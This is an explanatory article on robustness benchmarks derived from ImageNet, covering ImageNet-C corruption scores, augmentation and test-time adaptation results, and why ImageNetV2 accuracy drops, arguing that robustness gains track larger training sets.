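# Robustness benchmarks derived from ImageNet, and why they demand more training data than standard accuracy

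## What is ImageNet, and what does robustness mean for an image classifier?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Since 2009 researchers have used it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Since 2018 they have also derived harder test sets from it. Some add noise, blur or fog to ImageNet photographs, and others use new photographs from other sources or drawings of the same kinds of object. Researchers call a classifier robust if it keeps its accuracy on images like these. Most of these changes are easy for people to handle but were long difficult for classifiers. A classifier could match people on ImageNet itself after training on about a million images, but the models that have come closest to people on the harder tests were trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. This difference is the basis for the claim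 that robustness demands more training data than standard accuracy does.

### The task and its scores

The full ImageNet collection holds about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The usual benchmark is a subset, often called ImageNet-1k, that was used in a yearly competition from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that has been standard since 2012: 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld.

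The organisers gathered the pictures by entering the name of each class, in several languages, into Flickr and other search engines. They then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the intended class. Every image has one label, even if several objects are visible. Some classes differ only slightly, since 120 of them are breeds of dog.

A classifier ranks the 1,000 classes by how well each fits the image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks among the first five. The competition used top-5 accuracy, the looser measure. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), an influential entry, used the validation set as the test set for most of its experiments, and this is now the usual practice. "Standard accuracy" below means accuracy on the 50,000 validation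 images, top-1 unless stated otherwise.

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track. The textbook gives a trained person's error as about 5%, which a network called ResNet beat in 2015 with 3.57%. Top-1 accuracy had more room to improve. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists error rates equivalent to 56.5% accuracy for AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and 76.1% for ResNet-50, a mid-sized version of ResNet that is still a common reference point.

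### How models learn, and where accuracy stands in 2026

The simplest way to build a classifier is to train a network from scratch on only the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0% accuracy this way, about half a percentage point above the previous best for comparable networks.

Most of the strongest models were trained on other images before ImageNet. Developers pretrain a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on the task they care about. A variant that needs less computation freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final layer on the ImageNet labels. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Xray-Visual Models* and reached 89.3% accuracy with a model that Meta pretrained on billions of pictures from Facebook, Instagram and the wider web.

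Pretraining that uses no human labels is called self-supervised. In the first stage of training Meta's model, for example, the training procedure hides 75% of the patches in each image, and the network learns to reconstruct them. Later stages used the hashtags and captions that people had attached to their posts. DINOv3, whose pretraining was self-supervised, scored 88.4% in the same comparison, so pretraining without labels lowers the score only slightly here.

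Zero-shot classification also uses none of the ImageNet training images. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, and training moves each image's list closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture, CLIP converts the names of the 1,000 classes in the same way and picks the closest. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the examples ResNet-50 was trained on. A zero-shot model may still have seen the subject matter in training. Radford and colleagues searched the web for captions containing any of 500,000 terms, and they made sure that the list covered the categories of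 WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its classes. The best zero-shot score that Mishra and colleagues report for their own models is 83.3%.

Standard accuracy on ImageNet seems to have a ceiling near 90%. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured 90.1% for EVA-02, which they call the best model on ImageNet-1k, and 76.4% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. Both figures cover 625 of the 1,000 classes and use the original labels, many of which are wrong. The record in 2020 was already 88.4%. Six years of work and far larger training sets have added a point or two, so standard accuracy is now a poor way to tell which of two strong models is better.

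### How large the training sets are

Training sets grew enormously over the same years. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) traces this growth and introduces the largest set so far.

| Training set | Images | What comes with each image | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | one label, checked by people | Russakovsky and colleagues |
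| Full ImageNet | 14.2 million | one label, checked by people | Russakovsky and colleagues |
| YFCC100M | 100 million | titles and descriptions of varying quality | Radford and colleagues |
| JFT-300M and JFT-3B (Google) | 300 million; 3 billion | noisy labels | Wang and colleagues |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million | text from the internet | Radford and colleagues |
| LAION-400M, 2B and 5B | 400 million to 5 billion | text from the internet | Wang and colleagues |
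| Instagram photographs | up to 3.5 billion | hashtags | Radford and colleagues |
| WebLI (Google) | 10 billion | text from the internet | Wang and colleagues |
| ViSE (Meta) | 10 or 15 billion (the paper gives both) | captions from posts | Mishra and colleagues |
| WebLI-100B (Google) | 100 billion | text from the internet | Wang and colleagues |

The last set is about 78,000 times the size of the first. Web collections contain many near-copies of the same picture, so their counts overstate the number of distinct images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used a version of LAION-400M without the near-duplicates, which held just under 200 million images. Most models also go through their data repeatedly in training, so they process more images than the set contains. CLIP made 32 passes over its 400 million pairs, which comes to 12.8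 billion pairs counting repeats.

### Why a high score can mislead

The competition's organisers collected the validation and test images by the same method as the training images. This is good statistical practice and makes the contest fair, but it also means that any regularity in the training images, including an accidental one, also appears in the test images.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the standard example, in which a commercial image-tagging service labelled photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, so do nearly all the cows in a test set drawn the same way, and a classifier that has learned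 to recognise meadows will score about as well as one that has learned to recognise cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that testing on such images cannot distinguish the two classifiers, however many such images are used. Distinguishing them requires pictures of cows in other settings.

Beery and colleagues measured how a new location affects a classifier's accuracy. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, in the American Southwest. They fine-tuned a classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures from ten of the locations. It got 19% of the animals wrong in pictures taken at those locations on other days and 41% wrong at nine new locations, although the region and the mix of species were much the same. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background,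 lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. So the background explains many of the mistakes, but even after cropping, a new location more than doubled the error rate.

Switching from familiar cameras to unfamiliar ones is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and the images it has to classify. Images from the new source are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

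Whether a test set is OOD depends on the training set. ImageNet-C, the test set of corrupted photographs, was OOD for the models of 2019, whose training images were mostly clean. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the LAION collection and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise, blur and compression damage, so most of these corruptions are not new to a model trained on LAION. Web collections also contain many drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a program to separate natural photographs from paintings, sketches and other renditions. They estimated that renditions make up about 14% of their 200 million web images but only 1.2% of ImageNet's training set, or about 28 million pictures against 15,000. A web-trained model's good score on a test set of drawings therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to handle unfamiliar styles or simply saw a great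 many drawings in training.

### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for at least three different measurements.

One kind of robustness is average accuracy on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it for a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a set C of corruptions, such as fog or motion blur, chosen independently of the classifier. Each corruption c turns x into c(x), and corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions in C in proportion to how common they are. For example, if C contained only fog and blur, and both were equally common, a classifier that got 80% of the foggy images and 60% of the blurred ones right would have a corruption robustness of 70%.

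Robustness can also mean accuracy on unmodified images from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this a natural distribution shift, as opposed to the synthetic shifts that researchers make by altering pixels. No formula produces a natural shift, so researchers have to collect new pictures of the same classes. People also have to check the labels, so that a drop in accuracy reflects the classifier and not labeling errors. Researchers then compare a model's accuracy on the standard test set with its accuracy on the new one.

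Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure. An attacker targeting a particular classifier may alter each image, but only within a small limit. In one of the settings that Taori and colleagues tested, each colour value could change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would hardly notice. An image counts as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly after the attack.

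A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. The claim about training data covers corruptions and new images but not adversarial attacks. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but its pictures are unaltered photographs, chosen because a classifier had mislabeled them, and Taori and colleagues count it among the natural shifts.

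### The logit scale

Studies that compare accuracies across test sets often convert them to the logit scale first. An accuracy p becomes ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2, and 99% about 4.6. Accuracies below 50% become negative, so 10% is about −2.2. The conversion stretches both ends of the range. Going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of mistakes, adds 0.7.

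Taori and colleagues plot their models on these stretched axes and fit straight lines to the points. The choice of scale can change which test shows the larger gain. Suppose more training data raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% on the standard test and from 30% to 45% on a harder one. The gain on the harder test is larger in percentage points (15 against 10) but smaller in logits (about 0.65 against 0.81).

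## How does ImageNet-C test recognition of corrupted images?

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by running the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through programs that imitate common kinds of damage. The photographs keep their labels, and the undamaged originals are available for comparison, so any drop in accuracy comes from the damage.

### Fifteen kinds of damage

The 15 corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group imitates the grain of pictures taken in poor light (Gaussian noise), the uneven arrival of light at the sensor (shot noise) and data errors that give single pixels the wrong colour (impulse noise). The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The weather group adds snow, frost or fog, or brightens the picture. The digital group changes the contrast, stretches and squeezes small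 regions (elastic transformation), enlarges a low-resolution copy (pixelation) or applies JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, from barely visible to nearly destroying the image. Every photograph therefore has 75 corrupted versions, for a total of 3.75 million images. The programs also add random variation where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

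Researchers may train a model on any images and distort them in other ways, but Hendrycks and Dietterich ask them not to train on the 15 corruptions in the benchmark. The benchmark is meant to test how well a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen, and training on one type of corruption often helps only with that type. For example, networks trained on one type of blur still fail on other types. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) points out that training on Gaussian noise can even make a model worse at handling fog and changed contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, such as spatter on the lens, for tuning a method before testing it on the 15.

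A companion set, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's answers stay stable under tiny changes. It turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames with gradual changes, such as tilting, brightening or sliding sideways. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the model's top prediction changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. When the picture slowly changed in scale, ResNet-18, a small ResNet, changed its prediction in 15.6% of neighbouring pairs. The measure doesn't use labels, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to every frame would get a perfect score.

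### From error rates to a single score

Some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of the images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of the brightened ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. Let E₁ to E₅ be the model's top-1 error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ the error rates of AlexNet. The corruption error is

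CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. An mCE of 50 means a model makes roughly half as many mistakes as AlexNet, not that it gets half the images wrong.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on all images, clean ones included. The relative corruption error isolates the loss that the damage causes, by first subtracting the error rates on clean images, E₀ and A₀:

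Relative CE = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5A₀)

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

An example with invented error rates for a single corruption shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose AlexNet gets 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% of the images wrong as severity rises, and a newer model gets 40, 50, 65, 80 and 90% wrong. The sums are 395 and 325, so the newer model's corruption error is 325/395, or 82%. Suppose also that their clean error rates are 43.5% and 23.9%, the real figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50. Subtracting five times the clean error from each sum leaves 177.5 for AlexNet and 205.5 for the newer model, so the relative corruption error is 205.5/177.5, or 116%. The newer model is more accurate at every severity, but the corruption raises its error rate by an average of 41 percentage points, against 35.5 for AlexNet.

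This is partly because AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it can lose at most 56.5 points, whereas the newer model can lose 76.1. When the corruption is so severe that both models nearly always fail, the model that was more accurate on clean images will have lost more.

### The first results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks from several years of research.

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
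|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed, and that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images. The average accuracies support this. AlexNet's error rates on the 15 corruptions imply an average accuracy of about 21%, compared with 56.5% on clean images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, report an average of 39.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 76.1% on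 clean images. AlexNet therefore lost 35 points and ResNet-50 lost 37, or about 1.6 each on the logit scale, which partly adjusts for their different clean accuracies.

The conclusion doesn't extend to the last three rows of the table. DenseNet-121 is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more robust. ResNeXt-50 is one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, and its mCE is 8.5 points lower. These networks differ in how they combine information from different layers and branches. Larger versions did better still. So changing a network's design could improve robustness without more training images.

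### How researchers raised the scores

Most of the early improvements came from data augmentation, which adds variety by altering copies of the training images but doesn't add new photographs.

AugMix (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) makes each altered copy of an image in three steps. It first alters the original separately with three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It then averages the three results with random weights, and finally blends the average with the original so that the copy stays recognisable. Training also penalises the model for assigning different class probabilities to the original and two altered copies of it. AugMix uses no noise or blur, and its designers removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50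 from 80.6 to 68.4 (the baseline model was weaker than the one in the table above) and reduced the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

Style transfer repaints photographs in the style of various artworks. This preserves the objects' outlines but changes their textures, so training on both versions should make a network rely less on texture. Such training lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. In the AugMix experiments, however, style transfer raised the error on clean images to 27.2%.

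*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) added DeepAugment. It passes each training image through a network built to reproduce images, either after compressing them or at higher resolution. As it does so, it randomly changes some of the network's internal values, for example by setting them to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the object, but with distortions that nobody designed by hand.

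Schneider and colleagues instead changed the model at test time, without retraining it. ResNet-50 and many similar networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network to a standard average and spread. To do this, the network estimates the signals' original average and spread from its training images, then keeps those estimates fixed. Fog or noise shifts the signals, so the stored estimates no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues recomputed them from the corrupted test images, which requires no labels. The table compares the methods on one scale.

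| Training method | mCE | mCE after test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| Style transfer | 69.3 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, with the larger ResNeXt-101 | 44.5 | 38.0 |

All rows in the table but the last are for ResNet-50. Adaptation raised a standard ResNet-50's average accuracy on the corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%. It can work with few test images if the values computed from them are blended with the stored ones. With n test images and a weight N for the training data, the blended average is (N × stored average + n × new average)/(N + n). This lowered the mCE to 65.0 with groups of eight images and to 71.4 with a single image.

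Adaptation relies on information that the original benchmark does not provide, because the images used to compute the new values all share the same corruption at the same severity. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions, adaptation barely changed the error rate (61.1% before, 60.9% after). The method therefore suits a hospital scanner with a constant fault better than a website that receives pictures from many sources. It also did not help on ImageNet-A, where the error rate stayed above 99%. Where adaptation does work, its success suggests that the network could still detect the features it needed in the corrupted image, and that much of the error came from how those features were scaled.

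Adaptation didn't help models with very large training sets either. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone from 66.6 to 56.7, but when the same design was pretrained on Instagram photographs, mCE only fell from 51.7 to 51.6. Schneider and colleagues infer that pretraining on so many pictures had already removed the mismatch that adaptation corrects.

On ImageNet-C, a model could become more robust through better use of the same data, without a huge training set. Pretraining on Instagram images lowered the ResNeXt-101's mCE by about 15 points. Schneider and colleagues put the Instagram set at 3.5 billion images, while Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues give about 1 billion for a model from the same source. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs and altered copies of them, reached an mCE of 44.5, which is 7 points lower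 than the Instagram model's.

### Do the gains carry over to other corruptions?

Altered training images may resemble the test corruptions even when no operation appears in both. For example, AugMix can slide a picture sideways and overlay the copies, which produces something very like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined how much this matters in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They measured how similar two alterations are by comparing the average change each causes in the features of a trained network. They then trained networks on small images with 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error was clearly lower when at least a small share of the altered training images came close to the corruption (a rank correlation above 0.6).

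Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They programmed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a normally trained ResNet-50 would have about the same error rate on both benchmarks, and it measured 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. If augmentation makes a network robust in general, it should reduce error by similar amounts on both.

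| Training method (ResNet-50) | Error reduction on ImageNet-C (points) | Error reduction on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian, which comes close to training on the test because it adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image, kept an eighth of its gain. AugMix and DeepAugment kept a little more than half. The objection therefore applies to a large part of the improvement, but not all of it. Even these results depend on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian would have had almost no advantage over normal training, and AugMix would have had an advantage of only about 3 points.

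*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why some augmentation methods carry over better than others. It predicts that augmentation helps broadly if some of the altered images stay close to the originals, as they do in AugMix. Style transfer produces no images that close to the originals, and it gave no gain in the paper's tests, although it had helped in earlier tests.

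On the new benchmark, the Instagram model's error rate rose only from 38.1% to 39.2%, while that of the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix rose from 41.0% to 48.3%. The gap between them grew from 3 points to 9. The two networks differ in design and size, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of training data, but the Instagram model's robustness seems to have been less specific to ImageNet-C. It is also possible that Instagram photographs, many of which people edit before posting, contained effects similar to the new corruptions.

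Tuning methods to a benchmark is a problem beyond ImageNet-C. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveys 74 papers that measured an additional property of a system, such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve that measure, but in only 48 did they check the effect on other measures. Mintun and colleagues recommend reserving a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

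To test whether ImageNet-C's simulated corruptions reflect real ones, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. This evidence covers only blur, and gains on ImageNet-C carry over weakly to sharp photographs from new sources.

### Corrupted images and the models of 2026

Models trained on web-scale data tend to cope well with the original ImageNet-C corruptions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, as fairly robust to many of these corruptions, and presumes this is because they are common in the training data. Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C from distortions that are rare on the web.

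Everyday edits still reduce these models' accuracy somewhat. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine edits, most of them also found in ImageNet-C, at strengths meant to match ordinary use. The accuracy of a CLIP model classifying ImageNet pictures zero-shot fell from 68.4% to 59.0% under glass blur and to 60.1% under defocus blur, but only to 67.3% when the contrast changed. It lost about 4.5 points on average over the nine edits. DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, started at 86.6% and lost about 2 points on average and 4.4 at most. Liu and colleagues call the models they tested generally non-robust, which seems harsh for DINOv2. These losses are not comparable with the 37 points that ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet-C, where the damage is often far more severe.

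CLIP lost more accuracy than DINOv2, despite having seen almost three times as many images. This is weak evidence against the value of data, because this DINOv2 model was nearly four times the size of the CLIP model and had a final layer trained on ImageNet labels. Liu and colleagues also compared CLIP and DINOv2 models of equal size, measuring how much an edit to an image changed the list of numbers each model computes for it. Neither was consistently more stable. DINOv2 was more stable under JPEG compression, for instance, and CLIP under defocus blur.

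In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 vision-language models with 49 kinds of distortion. The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures, so the results concern more than naming objects. On the more visual of two question sets, the nine models in the main comparison got 85 to 91% right with clean pictures. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy on that set by 8.1 points on average, while a strong change in brightness, which looks much worse to a person, lowered it by 1.6. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from distortions that resize or warp the picture. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, though this may overstate the weakness, because flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about position.

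ImageNet-C is based on the assumption that corruption that looks worse to people is also harder for models. This often failed for the models that Saxena and colleagues tested, and mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur. Saxena and colleagues also report mCE values from 62.9 to 100 on the same questions, but they divide by the errors of Gemma 3, a 2025 model, instead of AlexNet's, so these values can't be compared with mCE values on ImageNet-C.

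Glass blur has been difficult for both older and newer models. It gave ResNet-50 its highest corruption error in 2019, and it was the most damaging of the nine edits for CLIP. Saxena and colleagues suspect that recent models struggle with it because they divide an image into small patches, whose contents glass blur scrambles. That can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet-50 doesn't divide images into patches.

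Corruption can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 19 corruptions and found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy. Some wrong answers happened to change to right ones, while the probabilities the models gave to the answer options became less reliable.

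## How much accuracy do models lose on new photographs and drawings, and is the loss predictable?

In 2019 and 2020, four groups published test sets of new pictures of ImageNet's classes. In their initial results, networks trained on ImageNet lost between about 11 and 56 percentage points of accuracy. On most such test sets, a network's standard accuracy is a good guide to its accuracy on the new pictures.

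| Test set | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | as little as possible: a repeat of the original collection |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 in all | 113 of its 313 | background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | style: paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | style: sketches only |

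### ImageNetV2: the same procedure, lower scores

By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models on the same 50,000 validation images for years, and some of the progress might have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by collecting new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals and asked online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency.

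The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequencies for both old and new pictures. For each class, they drew ten new pictures whose frequencies matched those of the old ones. For instance, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones. Finally, they checked the set by hand and removed mislabeled pictures.

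Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the most accurate network in the study from 82.9% to 72.2%. That network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level the 2013 and 2014 competition winners reached on the original task.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula described the results:

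new accuracy = 1.11 × standard accuracy − 20.2

If the formula also held at higher accuracies, a model would need 99.3% standard accuracy to get 90% of the new pictures right.

Each additional point of standard accuracy came with 1.11 points on the new pictures, so Recht and colleagues concluded that robustness improves as accuracy does. Whether the newer networks lost less than the older ones, however, depends on the scale. AlexNet lost 12.5 percentage points and the best network lost 10.7. But AlexNet's mistakes increased by 29% and the best network's by 63%, and on the logit scale AlexNet lost 0.50 and the best network lost 0.62.

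### Why is ImageNetV2 harder?

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures the sampling error is at most about one point. Overfitting to the old validation images is also unlikely. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have been affected most, and their gains over older models should have shrunk on the new pictures, but those gains grew slightly. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same number of points, which their test would not detect.

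They suspected the new pictures were simply harder. To check, they drew two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates.

| How the pictures were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

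Changing the selection frequency moved accuracy by 14 points. But the original validation images had an average frequency of only 0.71, lower than the matched set's, so by this measure the matched set should have been slightly easier. Instead, models scored nearly 12 points lower on it.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace most of this puzzle to measurement noise. They compare it to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

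Most of the candidate pictures from Flickr are worse examples of their class than the pictures that had already passed ImageNet's screening. When seven or eight out of ten workers select a Flickr picture, it is more likely to be a mediocre picture whose score was raised by chance, while an ImageNet picture with the same score is more likely to be a good one whose score was lowered by chance. Matching the scores therefore leaves the new pictures worse than the old ones.

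Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. They assume that the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and that those of the original images follow Beta(α+1, β). If n workers judge each picture, a share n/(n+α+β) of the matched set has the distribution of the original images, and the remaining (α+β)/(n+α+β) has that of the unscreened pool. This second share shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, it is 4/14, or 29%.

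Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The old images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had previously scored slightly higher, was now more than four points behind. Both scores were higher than in 2019, partly because the new workers were screened, but the earlier data show the same bias. When the team repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' judgements per picture, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise were the cause.

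To estimate how much of the drop remains without the bias, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new pictures to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. Using the 40 judgements directly reduced the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those judgements are still noisy, and correcting for the noise with a statistical model reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. This correction also lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, give or take 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that newer models gain more on the new pictures than on the old.

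This supports Recht and colleagues' view that the new pictures are harder and explains how that happened despite the matching. It also weakens the more worrying interpretation of their result, that a harmless change of source lowers a classifier's accuracy by 12 points. About 8 of those points come from a difference in difficulty that the matching was supposed to remove. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also be bias, because the noise model doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others, and because the old images have passed two rounds of screening, years apart, while the new ones have passed one. Still, the added difficulty may affect classifiers more than people. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

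### Do more of the new pictures show several objects?

Another possible explanation is that more of the new pictures contain several objects. Each picture has only one official label, so a classifier that correctly names another object in it gets no credit. Accuracy would then fall even if the classifier recognised objects just as well.

Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relabelled ImageNetV2 to find out how common pictures with more than one valid label are. They used a strong classifier to list 20 candidate labels for each picture, and two people marked all that applied. Five experienced annotators then reviewed the 6,425 pictures on which the two had disagreed or had left out the official label. They found that 47.9% of the pictures had at least two valid labels. An earlier relabelling of the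 original ImageNet validation images, known as ReaL, had found about 16%.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues rescored 315 models with both sets of labels in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (December 2024). With the official labels, the models lost between 6 and 14 points on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. A more demanding score takes as many of a model's top guesses as the picture has labels and compares them with the full set. It groups pictures by their number of labels and gives each group equal weight. By that score, the models lost between 0 and 6 points.

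The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two relabelling efforts used different procedures. Annotators chose from eight candidate labels per picture for ReaL and 20 for ImageNetV2. They find more valid labels when the list is longer, and each extra label gives a classifier another way to be right, so the rescoring probably favours ImageNetV2. An earlier study cited in the 2024 paper labelled 1,000 pictures from each set and found several objects in 30.0% of the original pictures and 34.4% of the new ones. This 4.4-point difference could explain at most about 4 points of the drop, even if classifiers failed on all the additional pictures with several objects.

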